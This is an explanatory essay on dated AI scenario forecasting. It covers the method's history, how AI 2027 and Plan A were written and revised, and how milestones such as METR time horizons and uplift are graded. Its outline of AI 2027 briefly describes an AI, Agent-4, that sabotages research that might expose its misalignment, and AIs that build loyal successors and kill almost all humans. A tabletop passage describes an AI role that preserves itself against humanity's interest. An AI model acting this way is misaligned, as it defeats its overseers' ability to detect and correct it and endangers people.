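# Scenario forecasting with dated milestones: how AI timelines are written, graded and revised

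## What a dated scenario is and where the method came from

A dated scenario describes one possible future period by period, and its author commits to what will have happened by each date. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the form to think through when machines might match or exceed human experts, and what companies and governments would do along the way. In the best-known example, *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might pass the best humans at every cognitive task before the end of 2027. They wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and that they had tried to be concrete and quantitative "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". This combination is unusual, because people who want accuracy normally ask for probabilities and don't normally expect a single scenario among many to be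 held to its dates.

### How it differs from other kinds of forecast

The more common way to forecast AI is to put a probability, or a range of values, on a single question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of this kind that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. About half the questions were about scores on benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest were about topics such as revenue, cyberattacks and public opinion. Answers like these are easy to score one at a time, but they leave out how higher benchmark scores would lead to higher revenue, or to anything else. A scenario includes those connections, but each step it adds makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

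The writer of a scenario cannot promise that the whole thing is likely. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland said the team wanted a story "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". They tried to get the big things right, such as the timeline and the degree of government involvement, and accepted that many details would be wrong. A writer who picks the most likely event at every step will also include too few drastic events. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month that something drastic happens. The most likely story for any one month has no drastic event, but over two years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, about 52%, if the months are independent. Lifland suspected that *AI 2027* still had too few such events.

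In trend extrapolation, a forecaster takes one measured quantity and extends its past course. A common choice in AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, took its figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about twice as fast from 2024 onward. Extending that trend gives a date for any chosen time horizon, but it doesn't account for how anyone reacts to the trend, including AI companies that start using their own systems to do research. *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that it relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation for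 2025 and 2026. After that, AI in the story speeds up AI research and changes the trends, and the text describes this part of the forecast as much less well grounded.

Corporate planners use the word "scenario" differently, to mean a set of plausible futures, none of which is meant as the prediction. Dated AI scenarios take their name and much of their reasoning from this practice, so the difference is easiest to see in the history.

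### From RAND to Shell to AI

RAND, a think tank with roots in American military research, dates its first work on scenario analysis to the late 1950s and 1960s. Fosbrook (2017), in the archival history *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, connects that work with doubts about calculation. In a 1957 survey of analytical techniques, the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical uncertainty", which comes from random fluctuation and can be handled mathematically, from "real uncertainty", which comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives. They thought no probability calculation could capture real uncertainty, and Kahn came to use scenarios to deal with it. He would imagine a situation, such as the outbreak of a war, and ask how it might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it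 along.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which soon sold the approach to companies as well as to the military. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), adapted from a book he wrote with Anthony Wiener, Kahn told critics who thought scenarios dangerously unrealistic that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He valued scenarios because they force analysts to deal with details that are easy to avoid in abstract discussion. He also warned against considering only the most probable course of events, since history often takes courses that observers would have found implausible.

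Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried it on the oil business. Wack recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that the first attempt combined two open questions, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. These were of little use because they only restated uncertainties managers already knew about. It helped more to separate what was still open from what past events had already settled. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, an observer knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. Shell's planners applied the same reasoning to oil and concluded that the market, which had long favoured buyers, would come to favour sellers. Shell began a trial of scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group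 in 1973.

The editors who introduced Wack's article credited the method with preparing Shell's managers for the oil crisis of that year, or at least for "the eventuality—if not the timing". Fosbrook calls a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits questionable. Timing is also where Shell's method differs from a dated scenario. Shell's planners did use dates and figures, charting what producer governments would take per barrel each year to 1985 under each of four scenarios. But they did not commit to any one of the four, and a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review concluded that planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". Someone who writes a dated scenario picks one course of events and commits to its timing.

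Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, made that choice for AI in a blog post of 6 August 2021, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. Kahn had started from a situation and looked for a path that could lead to it. Kokotajlo objected that "most stories are written backwards", with the author arranging events to reach a chosen ending, and he wanted to work in the order events happen. He fully expected the world to diverge from his story, but he asked anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate trajectory from 2021.

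*What 2026 looks like* was supposed to continue until the story reached a final outcome, good or bad, but it stopped at 2026 because Kokotajlo, as he later said, "chickened out". Its predictions were still accurate enough to establish his reputation as a forecaster. According to Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year after the post was published, and he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, to write the sequel with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

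### *AI 2027* in outline

The story begins in mid-2025, moves in blocks of several months to the end of 2026, and then goes month by month through 2027. It follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and concentrates on making them good at AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, Agent-3 reaches the level of a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August, and in December a superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's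 safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers didn't intend, and that it is sabotaging research that might expose it. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government figures votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending OpenBrain presses on, the AIs build successors loyal to themselves, robots build more robots from 2028, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to be aligned, though nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Power then passes to a small group of technology executives and American officials.

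These dates are from April 2025, and the authors no longer hold to them. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they judged that real events were moving about 70–90% as fast as those in the scenario.

### Why write one at all

AI 2027's case for writing scenarios is partly close to Kahn's, which is that writing a whole story makes people notice questions they had skipped. Kokotajlo found in 2021 that asking what would really happen next made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". The slowdown ending is a more specific example. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a version that ended well even if a pause of two or three months was too short to make AI safe. They failed because each draft needed geopolitical assumptions they found unrealistic. This does not prove that no such path exists, but the attempt showed people who wanted a hopeful ending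 which assumption it depended on. An abstract argument for slowing down could easily have missed this.

Another reason is that specific statements can turn out wrong in public. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and argued that concrete predictions, together with stated disagreements from other people, let people see years later who was right. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The argument is strongest for the parts of the story that name a date and a measurable level, and weaker for parts such as the inner goals of Agent-4. Lifland recalled giving the story's specific account a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and it is not obvious what observation would show whether it was right.

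Lifland thought that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish reading it. This is plausible, and the wide readership of *AI 2027* supports it to some degree. But a scenario that feels real also makes one possible future seem like the expected one, which is why the difference between the most likely date and the middle of the range matters.

### Mode, median and two kinds of forecast

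The mode of a forecast is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. For many familiar quantities the two nearly coincide, but for the arrival of a new technology they usually do not, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a forecaster in early 2025 gives these probabilities for the arrival of some milestone, that is, a defined event whose date people can check:

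| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Probability of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 9% | 11% |
| 2027 | 18% | 29% |
| 2028 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029 | 11% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 80% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

No year has a higher probability than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. But the forecaster sees a 71% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of that year. The running total of the probabilities passes 50% during 2029, which is the median. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail of later dates, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how long it can take.

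The year in the title *AI 2027* is Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely. When the project began, 2027 was also his median, but by publication his median had moved to 2028. The team kept the date because 2027 was still his mode and, as Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move faster than the story only about one time in five. In the table, that corresponds to arrival around the middle of 2027. Several newspapers later mistakenly compared the old mode with newer figures that were not modes.

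A date may also come from a model or from a person's judgment, and the two can differ by years. To forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic built simulations that give each uncertain input, such as the doubling time of the time horizon, a range of possible values. The computer draws a value for each input, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this many times. The model output is the resulting distribution of dates, before anyone adjusts it. (Running the model once with every input at its median gives a single date, which can be far from the median of all the runs.) An all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after accounting for what the model leaves out.

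In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. His all-things-considered median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that his median was later than the models' because they might rest on a poor framework or omit important factors, and because other approaches mostly gave later dates. Jurkovic made a smaller adjustment, from 2027 in both of his models to 2028. Outsiders can rerun the code with their own inputs, but they can only trust or dispute the forecasters' adjustments to the results.

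The adjustment can also make a forecast earlier. By January 2026 the team had a new model. Lifland's date for full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier. He chose the earlier date because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which he expected to speed up the later stages.

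## Writing the scenario period by period

Most of the modelling behind these dates came near the end of work on *AI 2027*, when much of the story was already written. This included the forecasts of timelines and of takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time on computing power and security.

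### Drafting forward, then starting again

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They were not aiming for any particular ending. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an August 2026 interview that, at each point in the story, the team wrote its best guess of what would most likely happen next.

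Drafting in this order makes the writer start each period from the situation at the end of the last one. A company that spends its money on a giant training run in the spring can't spend it again in the summer. But an early mistake also carries into later periods. A writer who gives China too few chips in 2026 will get both governments' decisions wrong in 2027, and may not notice until the draft is nearly finished. A complete draft shows which early details matter, which is a good reason to be willing to discard it and start again.

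Over 100 people commented on the drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The reviewers listed in AI Futures Project's *About Us* include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the field's claims, so the team also consulted people who did not already agree with it. One early reader, David Abecassis, wrote his own alternate branch. After publication, the project offered $100 for any error, at least $250 for an argument that would have made the team write a substantially different story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed by the alternatives people sent in, which "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped".

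### Tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The term comes from emergency planning. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines it as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator. In the AI version, each participant plays an influential figure, such as the American president or the head of an AI company, and pursues that character's goals.

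A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It opens in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. AI Futures Project has the players take over there because it was the last period that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team thought major government intervention was unlikely before then but expected governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

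In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a simulation with a dozen participants, whose roles included a president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI abilities grew at the pace of *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He rolled an AI that was not evil but would preserve itself when that conflicted with doing right by humanity.

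A writer working alone can easily make every character behave as the plot requires, whereas players with their own goals will look for moves that spoil each other's plans, including some the writer hadn't thought of. The sessions' outcomes have varied widely. All of them included cyberattacks, and most ended with superintelligence. In some, China or another power invaded Taiwan, or governments let the leading company take control. A few escalated to a third world war.

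Those results are not probabilities. The facilitator takes the speed of AI progress from the scenario, so even if most sessions end with superintelligence, that is no evidence that real progress would be that fast. Adler also pointed out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his. And when a player tries something inventive, the facilitator has to decide within minutes whether it works. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) studied 43 sessions of a similar game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act for governments and AI developers. That is enough sessions to see which strategies recur, but repeating the game doesn't correct a rule that is wrong about the world.

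### What people will do, or what they should do

*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction. The same team's next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. The announcement post, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, called the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election. The United States and China then make a deal to let each other and the public inspect their AI research. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s while researchers work out how to make it safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

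The team does not expect Plan A to happen. It gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo defended the plan by arguing that it is still good to recommend the right course to people who probably won't listen, as Zvi quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

A prescriptive scenario still contains a good deal of forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explained that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it would benefit them. The writer therefore has to forecast whether China would accept the scenario's deal if an American president offered it. The team thought it plausible that China would, partly because it was losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. Lifland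 agreed with his interviewer that the new scenario was optimistic about governments and forecast the technical work, whereas the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* did the reverse.

The main argument for putting a policy into a story is that doing so tests the policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes trying to write a plausible scenario in which a plan makes the world better, which the team calls scenario scrutiny. Many plans fail this test or turn out to have a gap. Under Plan A, for example, countries keep building data centres during the years of the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan addresses this by making the new data centres easy to destroy, so that a collapse would return everyone roughly to where they began.

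This kind of test cannot check the writer's assumptions. One reader commented under the announcement that the story needs political leaders to have accepted the AI safety community's view by 2028, and that it never considers whether the American government might take over the AI companies. Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He had come to think that serious domestic regulation would realistically come first and make a deal easier to get.

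In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, Larsen suggests writing more scenarios for comparison. These include rival plans, such as an indefinite halt, and versions of Plan A that change one important assumption, for instance by limiting computing power where the original mainly limits algorithms. The versions with a single change would probably be more informative, because if two plans are set in quite different imagined worlds, a reader can't tell whether the better ending is due to the plan or to the world.

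### The too-normal story

Choosing the likeliest continuation at each step of a predictive scenario can leave out events that are likely to happen at some point over many steps. A writer who asks month by month whether Lifland's 3% event happens will answer "no" 24 times in a row. Each answer is the best guess for that month, but the event is more likely than not to happen within the two years.

The error looks small with only one such event, but there are many kinds of drastic event. Suppose there are five, say a war, a stock market crash, a crippling cyberattack, the death of a leader and a huge leak, each with an independent 3% chance per month. The chance of getting through two years with none of them is 0.97¹²⁰, or under 3%, and the average number of events would be 5 × 24 × 0.03 = 3.6. A history with no drastic events is still more likely than any other single history, because each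 event probably won't happen in any given month, but it almost certainly understates how eventful the two years will be.

So a writer has to choose between the most likely path and a typical one, meaning a path with about as many surprises as a real period would have. *AI 2027* mixes the two, using the most likely answers to the big questions and plausible ones for the details. A writer can add surprises by deciding how often drastic events should occur, then rolling dice to determine which ones happen and when, much as the tabletop exercise does with the AI's values. But as Lifland recognised, any specific shock in the story will be improbable, and critics will point to it.

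### How long each period should be

Kokotajlo's 2021 post covered one year at a time, while *AI 2027* gives a page or two to each period and shortens the periods to single months in 2027. They get shorter because more happens in each month. With the 50% speed-up of early 2026, three months bring as much progress as four and a half months did at the old rate. If the speed-up later reached tenfold, one month would bring ten months' worth. A writer who kept to yearly steps would have to fit several generations of AI into one chapter.

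Shorter steps also give the writer room to show how people react. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher in August. In a single chapter on 2027, the writer could report both arrivals and skip what the company, the White House and Beijing did in the five months between, when their decisions matter most. *Plan A* goes back to a year per step, which makes sense for a story in which governments have deliberately slowed things down.

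A heading that names a month can suggest more precision than the writers had. Nobody on the team claimed to know that something would happen in August rather than October, and their medians for the main events differed by years. They had thought more about the gaps between events. Lifland said the takeoff forecast helped to place automated coding, automated research and superintelligence relative to one another. But the team worked out some gaps less carefully than others. In the race ending, almost all humans are killed two years after superintelligence arrives. When his interviewer asked why it took so long, Lifland said the team hadn't thought that much about the exact timing.

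### Companies, endings and numbers

*AI 2027* uses an invented leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. This also makes the forecast more general, since a statement about OpenBrain applies to whichever company is ahead at the time. It works less well if one company has the best coding model and another has the most revenue, because OpenBrain may not resemble either. In *Plan A*, as Alexander summarises it, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek go on training AI under the treaty. Real names are less awkward there because the story doesn't need one particular company to build the AI that goes wrong.

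After finishing the race ending of *AI 2027*, the team wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts. They thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland gave several reasons for including the hopeful ending, among them that it showed which decisions might separate success from failure, and that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than they were.

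The two endings split at the committee's vote on whether to slow down, but the slowdown ending also assumes that the company can make its AI safe with only a few months to spare. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should expect to. The good result depends on both the pause and the luck, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a short pause is enough. To separate the two effects, a writer would need at least two more endings, one where the company pauses and still fails and one where it races and avoids disaster.

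Organisations that write for policymakers often prefer a wider set of scenarios. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five, each with two endings. In one of them, Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five, which it describes as "plausible and stretching". A set like this covers possibilities that *AI 2027* leaves out, but it doesn't show what the writers expect to happen. *Plan A* is somewhere in between, with one full story and short sketches of the paths not taken. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that the sketches had less detail and trailed off ambiguously. Sketching the alternatives saves work, but leaves them less scrutinised than the recommended plan.

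Numbers are most useful in a scenario for things that people already measure and can measure again, and other statements can go without them. *AI 2027* shows a panel of figures beside the text, and the panel changes as the reader scrolls. The scenario's first big model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, about 200 times as many as GPT-4. The team prepared most of the figures for computing power early. They had nothing to measure for the AI's goals, so they listed hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story.

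Numbers also reveal disagreements that a phrase like "much slower" would hide. Larsen's list gives a best guess that cutting computing power tenfold would make the takeoff six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo, speaking to Lawfare a few weeks later, guessed about three times. If the same factor applied to each tenfold cut, a hundredfold cut would make the takeoff 36 times slower on Larsen's figure and about 9 times slower on Kokotajlo's, which is a large difference for a plan that depends on slowing it down. Numbers need proofreading too. One reader of *Plan A* found a footnote in which the world economy grew by "200x orders of magnitude", though the next sentence made it fairly clear that this meant 200 times.

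### The cost of changing the date

Lifland said that the team could adjust the numbers for computing power after writing the story without changing much else, but that moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant "a pretty large amount of work". A one-year delay would move the committee's vote from the autumn of 2027 to the last weeks of a presidential election campaign, and the characters would have different reasons for what they do. The number of chips, the gap between the American and Chinese companies, and the public mood would also have changed.

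The team considered setting the story about a year later when their views shifted. They decided against it because the change would take a lot of extra time and wouldn't affect the implications much, though they would have rewritten the story if 2027 had stopped looking plausible. By the time the detailed timelines and takeoff forecasts were ready, they mainly served to explain the team's reasoning and had only a modest influence on the plot.

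This was a reasonable decision about how to spend a small team's time, but it meant the date in the title was earlier than any of the authors' medians. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the front page explaining this. They would have avoided some of the confusion by including it from the start.

A writer can make late changes easier by drafting the crowded part of the story in months after some trigger, such as the first superhuman coder, and adding calendar dates at the end. This only postpones part of the work, because the story still has to fit with elections and the construction of chip factories. The tabletop exercise was much easier to move, because it needs only an opening situation. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a version, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, that starts in January 2028, nine months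 later than the original.

The team's next scenario, *Plan A*, uses a different default year for superintelligence, 2030. Kokotajlo explained that they were uncertain about timelines and wanted their scenarios to cover different years. The date was Larsen's median, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner.

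## Choosing intermediate milestones

Nobody can check a scenario's ending until its date arrives, and if the ending is superintelligence, that may be too late to act. Until then, readers have to judge the scenario by its intermediate milestones. Those in *AI 2027* range from a score on a coding test to a decision by the Chinese government, and some have proved much more useful than others.

### What makes a milestone useful

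A useful milestone comes early enough for people to act on it. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so a government that waited for the superhuman coder before drafting a law would probably be too late. A measurable speed-up in AI research a year earlier would be weaker evidence, but it would leave more time to respond.

Two people who disagree about the future should also be able to agree on whether the milestone has happened. This is hard when the evidence is inside a company. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) She relied partly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI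 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had removed from that report most of the evidence METR found most informative, so few outsiders could check her conclusion.

A milestone should be more likely if AI progress is fast than if it is slow. Leading companies will almost certainly release new models next year in either case, so a release is very little evidence of which is happening. The measure also has to remain useful until the milestone's date. If every leading model scores close to 100% on a test by the spring, scores on that test can't help readers tell in the autumn whether progress is fast or slow.

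### How much one milestone can change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast future, in which AI fully automates coding by some early date, and 70% to a slow one. She picks a milestone that has a 90% chance of arriving on time if the future is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 are fast, and 270 of those reach the milestone on time, as do 280 of the 700 slow ones. If the milestone arrives on time, the chance that the future is fast rises to 270/550, or about 49%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 30/450, or about 7%.

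This milestone's absence is stronger evidence against a fast future than its arrival is for one. Its arrival is 2.25 times as likely in a fast future as in a slow one, whereas its absence is six times as likely in a slow future as in a fast one. To confirm a fast future, a forecaster needs an event that hardly ever happens in slow futures, even if it often fails to happen in fast ones too. If an event has a 30% chance of happening in a fast future and a 2% chance in a slow one, its arrival would raise the forecast probability of a fast future from 30% to 87%, and its absence would lower it only to 23%. A scenario should include both kinds of milestone.

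A milestone is weaker evidence when it is unclear whether it has happened. If graders misjudged the original milestone 15% of the time, whether or not it had happened, a "yes" would raise the forecast to 44% instead of 49%, and a "no" would lower it to 14% instead of 7%. The forecaster also cannot update by the full amount for every milestone in the story. Scores on five coding tests mostly rise together, so the fifth adds little after the other four.

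### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score the answers. AI companies usually publish their models' scores at release, and independent testers often run the same tasks. Two people can easily agree on whether a model has reached 85%.

The main problem with using benchmarks as milestones is that they don't stay useful for long. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of 2027's models, let alone 2035's, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. The team behind *AI 2027* ran into this problem within a year. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists benchmarks among the things to watch in 2026. Apart from the coding time horizon, however, the benchmarks they now cared about most hadn't existed when they wrote the scenario, so they had made no predictions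 for them.

A score also shows which of two models is better, but not how much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a small step on a benchmark can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. So if a model scores 75% when the forecast was 85%, it is hard to tell whether it is two months or a year behind schedule.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon puts models of very different ability on one scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The published time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

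A milestone has to specify one of these success rates, because they can move differently. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. The 50% time horizon doubled from about 6 hours to 12, while the 80% time horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. If a scenario had included the milestone "ten hours by spring", its author could have cited the 50% figure to claim it was met, and critics could have cited the 80% figure to claim it was missed.

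The hours are easy to misread in other ways. METR's professionals don't have the background knowledge an employee would have, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. A two-hour time horizon means that an AI has about an even chance across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each one can be very different. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

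In 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models well. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new set was already "nearly saturated". With so few long tasks, the estimates became very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, but she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true figure. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

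The choice of curve also matters more near the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that for recent models, other reasonable curves could cut the 50% time horizon by up to 35% or double the 80% time horizon.

METR updated its time horizon measure in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The models did worse on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A scenario that uses the time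 horizon as a milestone for AI research therefore risks measuring mainly the part of that research that AI does best.

Longer tasks will not fix everything. Cotra wondered whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for work that takes several weeks. People can usually divide a long project among themselves, which they can hardly do with a one-hour debugging job, so it is less clear what the project's length measures. Equal multiples aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

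Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that shift equals nearly five months of progress, a serious error in a month-by-month scenario.

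The gap between test tasks and real work may be far larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the estimates were converted from another index of ability, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

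### Uplift

Uplift is how many times faster a kind of work goes with AI's help. It is closer to what a forecaster of AI research wants to know, and it gives a clearer target. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher noted that the *AI 2027* team's date for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one uncertain assumption about whether the growth of time horizons speeds up. The researcher suspected that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow that range considerably. By the summer of 2026, the *AI 2027* team also preferred uplift for dating that milestone.

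Nobody has measured well how much AI speeds up coding. METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers did some tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 and some without, and the tasks took longer with AI. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI made their coding twice as fast. In its April 2026 survey, the average answer was four times. A further METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Kokotajlo estimated that the true speed-up for coding was about two times.

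Self-reports are especially suspect, because employees of an AI company may overrate its product and even honest people struggle to estimate how long a task would have taken without help. One reader of the grading post pointed out that individual answers in the documentation for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% speed-up to a 700% one. If a scenario predicts a 3x speed-up by June, one grader can cite a survey to say it came true and another can cite a trial to say it didn't. AI Futures Project replied, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift." The team had set its starting figure for 2025 before METR's first trial came out, and later thought the figure had been too high.

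The writer also has to say what AI is speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that making a company's engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Research also needs computing power for experiments and good ideas about which ones to run, so faster coding and faster research need separate milestones.

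METR's assessment of Anthropic avoided some of the problems with self-reports by also estimating how fast the company's AI was improving. Mowshowitz summarises the result as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation, since more computing power or a good idea could also speed up progress.

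The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for uplift, because it can get close to 100% while uplift is still small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in early 2025 that the share would reach 90% within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened by late 2025, but he objected mainly to the measure. Anthropic's staff were then reporting speed-ups of only 20–40%, although AI was probably already writing most of the code the company kept.

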